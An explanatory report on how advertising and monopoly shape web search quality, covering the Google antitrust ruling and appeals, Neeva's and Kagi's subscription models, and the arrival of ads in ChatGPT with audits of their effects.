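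He added that better ads wouldn't settle the matter. If an ad is worth $10 to an advertiser and the runner-up's bid sets the price at $5, Google could adjust the auction to raise the price to $9. In a competitive market, another search engine could offer the same ad for $7. In Mehta's view, Google could charge $9 only because it had no such competitor.

The opinion is much more favorable to Google on search quality. Mehta called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine" and credited its engineers, steady innovation and good business decisions. The governments argued that a lack of competition had made Google lazy, citing employee complaints and a period when its index stagnated. Mehta wasn't persuaded, writing that search had changed dramatically in fifteen years, largely because of Google, and that there was little evidence of Google holding back new technology. The one clear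 exception was its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, which it launched in direct response to Microsoft's chatbot.

The court found that Google could have made its organic results worse without much harm to its business, but not that it had done so to sell more ads. Google might also have improved faster with stronger competition, but the governments didn't prove that either.

### Why people stay with Google

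A large field experiment has since tested why users stay with Google. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026; first version January 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited Americans in spring 2024 who searched on a desktop or laptop. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 of them kept it for the full two months. About 96% used Google at the start.

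The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups. The control group kept searching as before. Another group simply had to choose a search engine and received instructions for changing the default. Only 1.2% of that group picked Bing, which suggests that they strongly preferred Google.

But another group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks and then had to make the same free choice. When offered $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those who switched stayed with Bing after the payments stopped. In a follow-up survey of people who had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected. Many people had apparently preferred Google partly because they hadn't tried anything else. The researchers wrote in ProMarket that Google is better, but that users overestimate its lead.

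People in a third group accepted $10 to make Bing their default for just two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back, and two months later Bing still had 46% of their searches. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those surveyed said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

For half of the people in the $10 group, the extension also secretly made Bing worse by reversing the order of the organic results on each page, which put the best ones at the bottom. These people rated Bing's quality clearly lower than the others did, yet Bing's share of their searches afterwards was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. In a separate treatment, the extension removed most of Bing's ads, which didn't detectably win Bing any users.

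Reversing the results also reduced clicks on organic results from about 34% of searches to 27% and raised clicks on ads from 1.7% to 3.6%. The Bing bug had also increased ad clicks, but here the researchers worsened the results on purpose, with a random comparison group.

If each click kept its price, Bing would earn more from the reversed page unless it lost over half of its users. The loss in the Bing experiment was nowhere near that large. But advertisers would pay less for clicks from frustrated people who don't buy, and two months may be too short to show how many users would eventually leave. In Google's own experiment, revenue fell when results got worse. That experiment measured real revenue from Google's real users, so it is the better guide to whether worse results would be profitable for Google.

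Allcott and colleagues estimate from their results that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Google would still have a large majority. The study covers only desktop search, and people who take paid surveys may respond more readily to $10 than most people would. One author has done litigation consulting for Google, and three have worked at Microsoft Research.

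### Is the cause advertising or monopoly?

The case was about monopoly, so the court's opinion can't settle whether advertising is to blame. The opinion cites a legal article that helps separate the effects of monopoly from those of advertising. According to the article, a seller with captive customers may profit from lower quality if doing so saves money, or if the seller's interests are "adverse in some way to the consumers' preferences".

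The first reason applies to any monopolist. A subscription search engine with no serious competitors could also reduce quality or raise its fee. The second reason applies to search engines funded by ads, because a good organic result can take clicks away from an ad.

In the earlier rule, *R* > *n* × *V*, advertising produces *R*, the extra ad revenue, while monopoly reduces *n*, the number of users who leave. Bing had only a small share of the market when its bug raised its ad revenue, so the temptation doesn't depend on monopoly. But Microsoft had good reason to fear losing users. A search engine with 90% of the market and a default position on nearly every phone has much less to fear, especially if its users believe that the alternatives are worse than they are.

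Monopoly explains Google's ad prices better than ad funding does. Google could use squashing to charge advertisers more because they had no comparable alternative. Several advertisers told the court that they spent no more than 10% of their text ad budget on Bing because it had so few searches. A competitor with as many users could have charged less than Google while still being funded by ads.

Advertising and weak competition probably both harm search quality, and more competition would help with either. Removing advertising alone would remove the reason to prefer ad clicks to good answers, but a monopolist could still neglect its users. If advertising stayed, more competition would still put a search engine at greater risk of losing users it neglected, though this depends on people noticing. In the Bing experiment, people did notice the worse results, but most of those who would otherwise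 have stayed with Bing apparently still did.

### Spam

Search results can also get worse without the search company wanting it. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They looked for affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something. The commissions give people a reason to mass-produce shallow reviews and tune them to rank well.

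Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate links also tended to have simpler text. The search engines updated their rankings to counter the spam, which reduced it for a while before it returned. Google's results improved somewhat over the year.

All three search engines had this problem, so Google's monopoly can't be the whole explanation. Advertising is harder to rule out, because all three depend on it. DuckDuckGo also gets most of its ordinary results from Bing. A company that earned nothing from ads might work harder against spam, but it would face the same spammers. The study measured affiliate links and writing style rather than whether readers found a good product, and a page with affiliate links can be an excellent review. Its data end in 2023, before Google began putting AI answers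 above the results for most of its American users.

### The remedies and the appeals

In September 2025, Mehta issued a second opinion on what Google had to change. He rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and its Gemini assistant, but let Google keep paying for default positions, partly because ending the payments would hurt companies that depend on them. In December 2025 he limited default deals to one year. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and let them buy its search results and ads for a time.

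The main change for advertisers is that Google must publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. Mehta meant this to stop Google from raising prices through quiet adjustments like those he had described. Disclosure should make such adjustments harder to hide, which helps because so many advertisers blamed themselves for the increases. But an advertiser that learns why its clicks cost more still needs somewhere else to spend the money. Mehta didn't make Google restore the detailed search reports or the option to bid only on exact keywords.

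Users would benefit mainly through stronger competition, and Allcott and colleagues' estimates suggest that sharing data may not add much. In a part of their study they consider more speculative than the rest, they calculate that if Bing had Google's data on searches and clicks, the share of searches in which people click on Bing's top result would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They expect more from making people try another search engine before they choose, though Mehta's remedies require nothing like this. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 percentage points, but it would leave many people with a search engine they like less, at an estimated cost of $73 per person per year. Adding a choice screen after a trial period would cut Google's share by 15 points, with almost no loss to users.

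AI assistants may create more competition in search. In 2024 Judge Mehta wrote that AI might fundamentally change search some day, "but not anytime soon". A year later he set rules that covered Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

Both sides appealed in early 2026. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. It argues that it competed on the merits and that doing so is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court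 To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

The two sides are fighting in Mehta's court over how to carry out the remedies. Google says the enforcers are demanding more than he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. But both sides have jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

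## Neeva and Kagi, search engines paid for by their users

Two small American companies have tried to run a search engine on subscriptions instead of advertising. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, less than two years after launching it. Kagi has sold subscriptions since 2022 and has about 75,000 members.

### What happened to Neeva

Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's ads, and Vivek Raghunathan, a former vice-president of monetization at YouTube, founded Neeva. In a post that MediaPost (2023) quotes, they wrote that after more than a decade in search and search ads, they believed there was room for a search engine that put users ahead of advertisers.

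Neeva launched in the United States in 2021 for about $5 a month and added a free version six months later. It reached more than 600,000 users, the vast majority on the free plan, according to Mezha.Media. Free users who see no ads cost money to serve but bring in no revenue. If one user in ten had paid $5 a month, Neeva would have taken in $3.6 million a year. That would hardly have paid its staff of just under 50, let alone a search engine's large computing bills.

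Neeva then turned to AI. It built a feature that combined several search results into one written answer with citations, and launched it before Google or Microsoft had anything similar, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*. But Google and Microsoft could soon offer AI answers to their existing users, while Neeva still had to attract users.

On 20 May 2023 Neeva's founders announced that the search engine would close on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Google search competitor Neeva shuts down to focus on enterprise* (2023) notes reports from three days earlier that two data companies, Snowflake and Databricks, were in talks to buy Neeva. The founders blamed the economic climate and the difficulty of finding users. They wrote that changing a browser's default search engine was needlessly awkward and that many people didn't know the difference between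 a search engine and a browser. They added that getting people to pay was "actually a less difficult problem" than getting them to try Neeva.

### What Kagi charges

Vladimir Prelovac founded Kagi in 2018 and launched its search engine in June 2022. Its prices, before tax, come from Kagi's *Plan Types*.

| Plan | Price per month | Searches | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Free | 100 in total | 100 interactions |
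| Starter | $5 | 300 | Up to 300 interactions, standard models |
| Professional | $10 | Unlimited | Standard models |
| Ultimate | $25 | Unlimited | Premium models, larger allowance |

Kagi also sells family and team plans. If a subscriber doesn't use Kagi for a month, Kagi credits the full fee toward the next month, but even one search loses the credit. The policy is unusual, since many subscription businesses profit from customers who have forgotten they are paying.

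Kagi tells new customers that they are very unlikely to need more than 300 searches a month unless they are among the top 1% of searchers. Its own members search much more than the average Google user, who Kagi says makes about 100 searches a month. An undated copy of Kagi's statistics page shows 62,191 members and 1,063,200 searches in a day, which is about 17 per member, or roughly 520 a month.

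Kagi's membership has grown steadily, from about 2,600 paying customers three months after its launch to 50,000 members in June 2025 and more than 75,000 in November 2026. In mid-2024 Kagi (2024) wrote that it would have a million paying users within 36 months if growth continued at the same pace. With about seven months of that period left, it has less than a tenth of that number.

But Kagi can survive at this size because it never raised much money. Prelovac put in about $3 million, and 93 users invested another $2.55 million in two rounds, according to Kagi's *About*. Its revenue passed $1 million a year in 2023, according to Kagi's *History*, and it announced in 2024 that it had become profitable. A year later it described its profit margins as "already quite narrow".

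### How its results differ

Most of Kagi's results come from other companies' indexes, the stored copies of the web that search engines look things up in. Kagi sends a typical search to about a dozen sources at once, then merges and reorders the results. It also adds results from its own small indexes, which focus on personal blogs and discussions.

Kagi ranks pages lower if they carry many ads and trackers. It argues in *Search Sources* that spam sites are mostly funded by ads, which makes them easy to detect. This is probably the clearest case of a subscription changing what a search engine can do, because Google sells the ads on many such pages and would lose money by applying the same rule. The rule is crude, however, since a good newspaper may carry many ads, and a page that earns affiliate commissions, like many of the product reviews that Bevendorff and colleagues studied, may carry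 very few.

Users can also change the ranking by raising, lowering, pinning or blocking any website. "Lenses" restrict a search to one part of the web, such as forums or academic sites, and another setting hides AI-generated images. Advertisers would dislike a button that permanently removes their sites from someone's results, but Kagi has no advertisers. The button only helps people who put in the effort, and the effort required is growing. The German blogger alexolma (2026) writes in *Die Aboverlängerung für Kagi steht an*, a post about renewing a Kagi subscription, that sorting out bad sites by hand was once a decisive advantage but is now too much effort because there is so much AI-generated junk.

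Kagi claims that its results are better than Google's, but supports this with testimonials rather than measurements. Several technology journalists agree, including one who wrote about replacing Google with Kagi in 404 Media's *Friendship Ended With GOOGLE Now KAGI Is My Best Friend*, but that was a personal impression. A proper test would have people choose between the two sets of results without knowing which search engine produced each. Without such a test, Kagi's claim remains unverified, as Neeva's was. Paying members do keep renewing, which is some evidence of better results, but they may be renewing for the privacy, the controls or the lack of ads.

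### Dependence on Google's index

In January 2026 Kagi listed the companies that license their results to it directly, including Brave, Mojeek and Russia's Yandex. It has no such agreement with Google or Microsoft. Microsoft's terms prohibited reordering Bing's results or mixing them with others. In 2023 Microsoft announced price increases of up to tenfold for some customers, and in August 2025 it shut down the service that supplied them with results. Google would supply results only with its ads and wouldn't let Kagi change how the results looked.

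Kagi buys copies of other search engines' results from third parties. It calls these purchases "gray-market workarounds" and wants to stop as soon as it can get a proper licence. It may have to stop sooner, because in December 2025 Google sued one of the companies in this trade, SerpApi, for scraping its results. The remedies in the antitrust case would help Kagi a great deal if they survive the appeals, because Google's licences to competitors would last five years and couldn't require them to carry its ads. Kagi is also looking for other sources. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists requests to add two newer indexes, Staan and the Open Web Index, among November's improvements.

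Kagi's dependence on other companies' indexes weakens it as proof that subscriptions can replace advertising. Advertising paid for the indexes at Google and Microsoft, while Kagi's subscribers pay only for access to them and for Kagi's reordering of the results. Kagi estimates that Microsoft spent about $100 billion on Bing over twenty years. A subscription search engine that had to crawl the whole web itself would need far more subscribers or a much higher price.

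### How Kagi charges for AI

Kagi has two main kinds of AI answer. Quick Answer, which counts as part of search, gives a short summary with sources when a user ends a search with a question mark. Kagi Assistant is a chatbot that offers models from several companies and can search with Kagi.

Kagi limits use of its chatbot, Assistant, by cost. When it opened Assistant to all subscribers in 2025, it said each could use AI up to the value of their plan, minus 20% that it kept for search and other costs. Subscribers could therefore ask many more questions if they chose cheaper models. Kagi expected 95% of users never to reach the limit, but the ten heaviest users accounted for about 14% of the total cost.

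In an undated survey of its members, Kagi wrote that an AI operation costs it 10 to 100 times less than a search, so people who only search are the more expensive customers. This can be consistent with the limits on AI use, because a short question to a small model costs almost nothing, while a few people were putting up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) a week through the most advanced models.

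Kagi's translation service is a better warning of what can happen when use grows and revenue doesn't. It was free for everyone until Kagi abruptly ended unrestricted free access. In September, Kagi (2026) explained that the service's popularity had made it "considerably more expensive to operate". Heavy users now pay $8 a month. In October, Kagi moved subscribers on the $5 and $10 plans to the limited free version, so they got less for the same fee. An ad-funded company could have put ads on a popular free product instead.

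### Revenue per user

Kagi's $10-a-month plan costs $120 a year. If members pay that much on average, 75,000 of them bring in $9 million a year. The average could be lower or higher, since the Starter plan costs $60 a year and the Ultimate plan costs $300.

A rough estimate for Google can start from two figures in the antitrust case: search ad revenue of $146 billion in 2021 and the 2019 target of 1.85 billion daily users. The figure of 8.5 billion searches a day comes from AICW's *Kagi Search Guide*, a weak source.

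| | Google | Kagi |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $146 billion | $9 million |
| Users | 1.85 billion | 75,000 |
| Revenue per user per year | $79 | $120 |
| Searches per user per day | 4.6 | 17 |
| Revenue per search | 4.7 cents | 1.9 cents |

The Google column mixes figures from different years and divides revenue by daily users. Many people use Google less than daily, so its actual revenue per person is below $79. Even so, Google and Kagi earn the same order of magnitude per user. Kagi earns less than half as much per search as Google because its members search nearly four times as often.

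The worldwide average also combines countries with very different revenue per user. If the United States supplied 45% of Google's search revenue and had 280 million users, both of which are assumptions, Google would earn about $235 a year from the average American user. That would be about twice what Kagi earns from someone on its $10-a-month plan. To replace that income, Google would have to charge every American user nearly $20 a month, including those who search once a day and never buy anything.

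With a flat fee, a student looking up a date pays the same as someone who is about to buy something expensive. Google, which relies on advertising, earns the most from people about to make expensive purchases and almost nothing from the student.

### What a search subscription rewards

Suppose each search on an unlimited plan costs Kagi one cent. In 2023 Kagi charged 1.5 cents for each search beyond a plan's limit. A member who makes 520 searches a month would then cost Kagi $5.20 of a $10 fee. If better ranking reduced that to 400 searches, Kagi would keep another $1.20 a month. Turning off spell correction, one of the "user negative ways" in Ben Gomes's draft email, would make members search more, which would only raise Kagi's costs.

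The $5 plan, by contrast, has a limit of 300 searches, and loading more results counts as another search. If subscribers have to load more results to find the right page, they run out sooner and may move to the $10 plan. So Kagi could in principle gain from poor results on this plan, much as an ad-funded search engine can. This is unlikely to affect its ranking, because the same ranking serves the unlimited plans and annoyed customers can cancel. But the conflict comes from charging by use, and it would matter more at a company that sold most of its searches that way.

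Skimping is a more realistic danger. Kagi says it looks for the best results from all available sources regardless of cost. If it quietly dropped the most expensive source, it would save money on every search, and few subscribers could tell why their results had become slightly worse. Even reversed results drove few people away in Allcott and colleagues' Bing experiment. People who pay $10 a month for search are surely pickier, but they would still cancel only over a decline they noticed.

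Kagi wouldn't want its members to stop searching, either. The blogger alexolma used to make about 600 searches a month, now makes perhaps ten a day, and feels that the subscription is worth less, despite still being happy with the results. Kagi's ideal customer has many tasks and finishes each in a single search, which is close to what Shashi Thakur wanted for Google in his shopping-mall comparison. A subscription makes this easier for Kagi to want, because shorter visits don't reduce its revenue in the meantime.

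A subscription company also has little reason to serve people who can't pay. Kagi makes small exceptions. It lets anyone run 50 searches without an account and another 100 after registering. Kagi (2025) also announced free access for public library users, with libraries to pay a discounted fee after the first year. In their January 2026 post, Prelovac and his colleague Raghu Murthi proposed a taxpayer-funded search engine alongside ad-funded and subscription services, which comes close to conceding that paid search can't be for everyone. Brin and Page had also looked outside the market for a remedy, to universities.

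### Why so few people pay

Neeva's founders blamed the difficulty of getting people to try a new search engine, which Google's default agreements add to. Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives them some support, since a third of those who were paid $10 to switch to Bing stayed with it. Kagi seems to have the same problem. It buys no ads and relies on word of mouth, and it stopped requiring an account in November 2026 because members found it hard to recommend something their friends couldn't easily try.

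But Neeva's numbers count against its founders' explanation. Hundreds of thousands of people got past the defaults and tried Neeva, and the vast majority didn't pay. Perhaps more would have paid if there had been no free version, but Neeva had started that way and evidently wasn't satisfied with the result.

DuckDuckGo helps to separate the two explanations, because it faces the same defaults as Kagi but is free. According to figures that Kagi cites, it had 0.89% of the world's searches in October 2025, against 90% for Google, or about one search for every hundred on Google. Kagi's million searches a day come to about one for every eight thousand on Google, so DuckDuckGo handles about eighty times as many searches as Kagi. Defaults, habit and Google's quality explain the gap between Google and DuckDuckGo. Price probably explains much of the gap between DuckDuckGo and Kagi, but it can't explain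 all of it, because DuckDuckGo is also older and better known.

Kagi's history also suggests that price matters and that people who search a lot dislike having to count their searches. In March 2023 it announced a $10 plan with 700 searches and a $25 plan with unlimited searches. It later made the $10 plan unlimited, and its own chart shows membership growing faster afterwards, though there were other changes too, including a good deal of favourable press.

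Many people may not mind search ads enough to pay to avoid them. When Allcott and colleagues removed most of Bing's ads, Bing did not detectably gain users. A subscription search engine therefore has to be clearly better in some other way, and its main competitor, Google, is free and, in Judge Mehta's view, the best in the industry.

About one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users had a subscription, by the figures Xu and colleagues cite, even though ChatGPT also has a free version. This makes a general refusal to pay unlikely. Subscribers seem to be paying for something they couldn't do before, such as having a program write and reason for them, while a paid search engine offers a cleaner version of something they already have. AI subscriptions now compete with Kagi for the same money, and alexolma cites them as a reason the Kagi fee has become harder to justify.

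## Advertising in ChatGPT, Google's AI answers and Copilot

Most ChatGPT users have no subscription, and in February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some of them. Google and Microsoft also sell ads around their AI answers. All three companies label these ads and separate them from the answer. This rules out the crudest way of steering users, which is to disguise ads as part of the answer, but the companies can still consider ad revenue in most other product decisions.

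### From "last resort" to $1 billion a year

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort for us as a business model", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). He later softened this view in an interview quoted by DesignRush, saying he still didn't like ads much but thought there might be a tasteful way to do them. He said he would be happier charging a fee of about 2% when someone bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's research tool, and that OpenAI would never take money to change a product's placement.

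OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In a set of principles released with the announcement, OpenAI promised to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue, and to keep answers "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising" (The Digital Voice, *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*). The company was short of money at the time. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* cites revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and internal documents that forecast a $14 billion loss for 2026.

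The test began in the United States on 9 February. In late March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and people can dislike an ad without dismissing it. By about 1 April the ads were earning at a rate of just over $100 million a year. In May OpenAI added bidding per click and a self-service tool, Ads Manager, which opened the system to small businesses. On 31 August OpenAI announced that the rate had reached $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. Three months later, just after Cyber Monday, the rate was $3 billion.

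### Who sees the ads

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI limits ads to logged-in adults on the two cheapest plans, Free and Go. Go costs $8 a month, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model*.

| Plan | Ads | How to avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | Accept fewer free messages a day, or upgrade to Plus or Pro |
| Go | Yes | Upgrade to Plus or Pro |
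| Plus and Pro | No | |
| Business, Enterprise and Education | No | |

A free user can therefore refuse ads without paying, by accepting fewer messages. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many fewer. Someone who asks a few questions a day may lose nothing, while someone who uses ChatGPT all day could lose a good part of that use. The choice also lets OpenAI measure how many people will give up some of the product to get rid of ads. Google never had this measurement in its search business, and OpenAI hasn't published its own.

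In its announcement, OpenAI offers this trade only on the Free plan. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, still sees ads, and has to move to a more expensive plan to avoid them. Charging users therefore doesn't by itself remove advertising.

OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be. It also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, though it isn't always clear what falls under them. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) describes a real case in which someone asked ChatGPT how to build muscle and saw ads for workout services, fitness equipment and meal deliveries. Most people would probably call that a fitness question rather than a health one, but someone recovering from an illness or an eating disorder could ask a similar question.

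### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the steps.

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look up ads that might match.
2. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
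3. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and how likely people are to engage with it. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and campaign budgets, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction program, rather than the language model, decides which ad wins and what it costs.
5. A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. ChatGPT puts the ad below its answer, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

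The ad system uses separate models and code from those that write the answer, so a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the answer.

In February OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that by May OpenAI was running a second-price auction weighted by relevance. Relevance is still the main factor, but bids now count too, so the most relevant ad can lose, as it could in the example of the two Lisbon hotels.

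Advertisers can also influence the relevance score by giving OpenAI "context hints" along with the ad. These are sentences about what they sell, who might want it and when. Users see the ad, which has a title of up to 50 characters and a description of up to 100, but not the hints. In the following example, a gym and a meal-kit company compete to advertise to someone who asks how to build muscle. The figures are invented and assume that an ad's score is its bid times its relevance.

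| | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | $2.00 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Meal kits, no hint | $3.00 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Meal kits, with a hint about protein after training | $3.00 | 0.6 | 1.80 |

The gym wins without the hint and pays $1.50 a click, but with the hint the meal-kit company wins and pays $2.67. OpenAI earns more per click, and the user sees a different ad even though the question and the ads haven't changed.

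Zhang and colleagues tested context hints on their own ranking systems, since OpenAI's is private. They gave hints to one ad at a time and compared its position with and without them more than 1.19 million times. Hints raised an ad by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average, depending on the set of questions. Adding more hints raised ads further. In one setup, three hints raised an ad by 1.27 places and a hundred raised it by 3.16. If every advertiser wrote hints, much of this advantage would presumably cancel out. The researchers did not check whether the ads that rose were better for the user. A hint can give the system true and useful information about a product, but it can also be just a well-written claim meant to suit everyone.

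### What answer independence promises

OpenAI promises answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also says that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it always labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer.

This rules out selling a mention in the answer or changing the answer to suit an ad, but the answer could still influence which ads appear. ChatGPT's reply about building muscle discussed protein, which links it to the ad for high-protein meals below it. An answer that names products or raises a need gives the ad system more to match ads against, even if the model that writes it has no information about ads.

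The January wording, "never by advertising", covers more than a promise about ads would. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT. When someone asks about sore feet, both suggest the same stretches, and the second also offers to help choose new shoes. No shoe company has influenced either answer. But the second version leads to more conversations about shopping, and if OpenAI chose it because it earned more from ads, advertising would have changed what ChatGPT says. A rule about individual ads would not prevent this, and Google's firewall between search and ads had the same gap. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has made such a choice, and some people may want help choosing shoes.

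The promise also does not limit how many ads OpenAI shows or when in a conversation they may appear. OpenAI's exclusions for minors and sensitive topics are separate rules. The company has said it will expand as its safeguards mature.

OpenAI is also selling products that are partly ads and partly answers. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by a business. The sponsor's interests naturally influence what the agent tells people, and the chat happens inside ChatGPT, where users expect independent answers. The Next Web (2026) had raised a similar worry in April about conversational ads that OpenAI's partner Smartly was helping to build.

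Commissions are another gap. OpenAI has built checkout tools for buying products through ChatGPT. If it takes a fee on these sales, as Altman once suggested, it earns more when people buy, even if no ad appears. A flat fee from every shop would give OpenAI no reason to prefer one shop over another, but OpenAI would still have a reason to prefer answers that end in a purchase.

Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence on AI answers into four tiers. The first and most visible is the mention of a product. The second is framing, such as describing a whole category of products more warmly. The third is redirection, in which the assistant moves the user toward an action such as opening a shop's website, and the fourth is the gradual shaping of what people want. A label works for the first tier because it can be attached to the product mention, but the other three may leave nothing on the screen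 to mark as sponsored.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone with a free account can check whether ads are labeled and appear below the answer, but checking whether ads influence answers is much harder. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities.

Influence = chance of recommending the product with the commercial intervention − chance of recommending it without

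An outsider sees only the first of these. They could instead ask the same questions on a Free account, which has ads, and a Plus account, which doesn't, and compare the answers. But the plans may also use different models. And if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to encourage shopping, it could do so on both plans, and the comparison would show no difference.

ChatGPT's answers also vary from one request to the next. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 responses to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. So if a brand appears today but didn't yesterday, that isn't evidence that it paid. To detect a rise in one brand's share of recommendations from 20% to 22% by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 6,500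 answers with ads and 6,500 without. This is feasible, but it would cover only one brand and one kind of question.

Auditing the API, which programmers use to send questions to OpenAI's models automatically, would be easier but could miss what happens in the product people use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, for the same question, ChatGPT's website and its API shared on average only 12% of their source websites.

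Their study also shows why the promise matters more for ChatGPT than for a page of links. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A user may take "I would buy this one" as advice from a knowledgeable friend, so influence over such sentences would be worth far more to advertisers than a place in a list.

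OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty about whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers by letting independent auditors compare answers with the ad business switched on and off, and by publishing the measures it uses to decide whether to launch a new version. Until then, the main evidence that the ad and answer systems are separate is OpenAI's own description.

### Ads during the wait, and closer targeting

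On 5 October OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT is making an image. Its example is a grocery shop's ad with product pictures and a "Learn more" button. On 10 November, Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that the format seemed to be live.

An ad shown while ChatGPT generates an image takes no space from the answer, and people have little else to look at. But it gives OpenAI a small reason to care less about speed, because an image that appears at once leaves no time for an ad. OpenAI also has reasons to be fast, including the cost of computing time and competition. Google once started a project to speed up its results because Bing's arrived sooner. Even so, ads could make ChatGPT slower without influencing its answers. Outsiders could check by timing image generation on plans with and without ads,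 though paying customers may get faster service anyway.

Targeting has also become more precise. At first, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, and it promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By the end of August, advertisers could also choose places and types of device, and could use "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually means lists of people who are already customers or have visited the advertiser's website. OpenAI also offers advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code for their websites that reports whether people who clicked an ad then bought something. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for outcomes such as a sale.

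Under OpenAI's rules, advertisers still can't read conversations and receive only totals, such as views and clicks. Users can turn off personalization and delete their ad data. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains that the system always considers the current conversation and uses signals from the rest of a person's ChatGPT activity only if personalization is on. The ad system therefore uses conversations that advertisers can't see, even when personalization is off.

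Better targeting isn't necessarily bad for users. On Facebook, people spent less time on the site when their ads had been chosen for somebody else. OpenAI also cites a technology partner that found that more than 80% of visitors from its ChatGPT ads were new customers. If this is typical, ChatGPT's ads are more like those Brin and Page made an exception for, from advertisers with something new to offer, than like the ads eBay bought on searches for its own name. But this is one partner's result, and OpenAI chose it for an announcement about its success.

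### The first large audit

In August 2026 Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first large study of these ads by outsiders. They created 91 simulated accounts, held 127,801 conversations with ChatGPT in the US market and recorded 3,602 ads. That is about 28 ads per thousand conversations, a far lower rate than shoppers see on Google. The ads were clearly separated from the answers, which supports OpenAI on this point. Three of the researchers also wrote about the study for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

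The more surprising result concerns income. For every extra $1,000 of income in an account's area, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. The odds are the chance of an ad divided by the chance of no ad. A 2% drop sounds negligible, but it compounds. For two areas whose incomes differ by $50,000, the calculation is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The odds of an ad in the richer area are about 36% of those in the poorer one. If the poorer area had the study's average of 28 ads per thousand conversations, the richer one would have about 10.

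A factor published as 0.98 could have been rounded from anything between 0.975 and 0.985. Multiplying it by itself fifty times would therefore leave between 28% and 47% of the odds. The calculation also assumes that the effect is equally strong at every level of income.

The result doesn't show that OpenAI or its advertisers targeted poorer people, because areas with different incomes also differ in other ways, such as which shops and services operate there. The study used only 91 accounts, so its estimate rests on a limited number of places, however many conversations each account held. Simulated accounts also lack the long personal history that OpenAI uses to choose ads for real people. The study covered the system's first months, when the number of advertisers was changing quickly.

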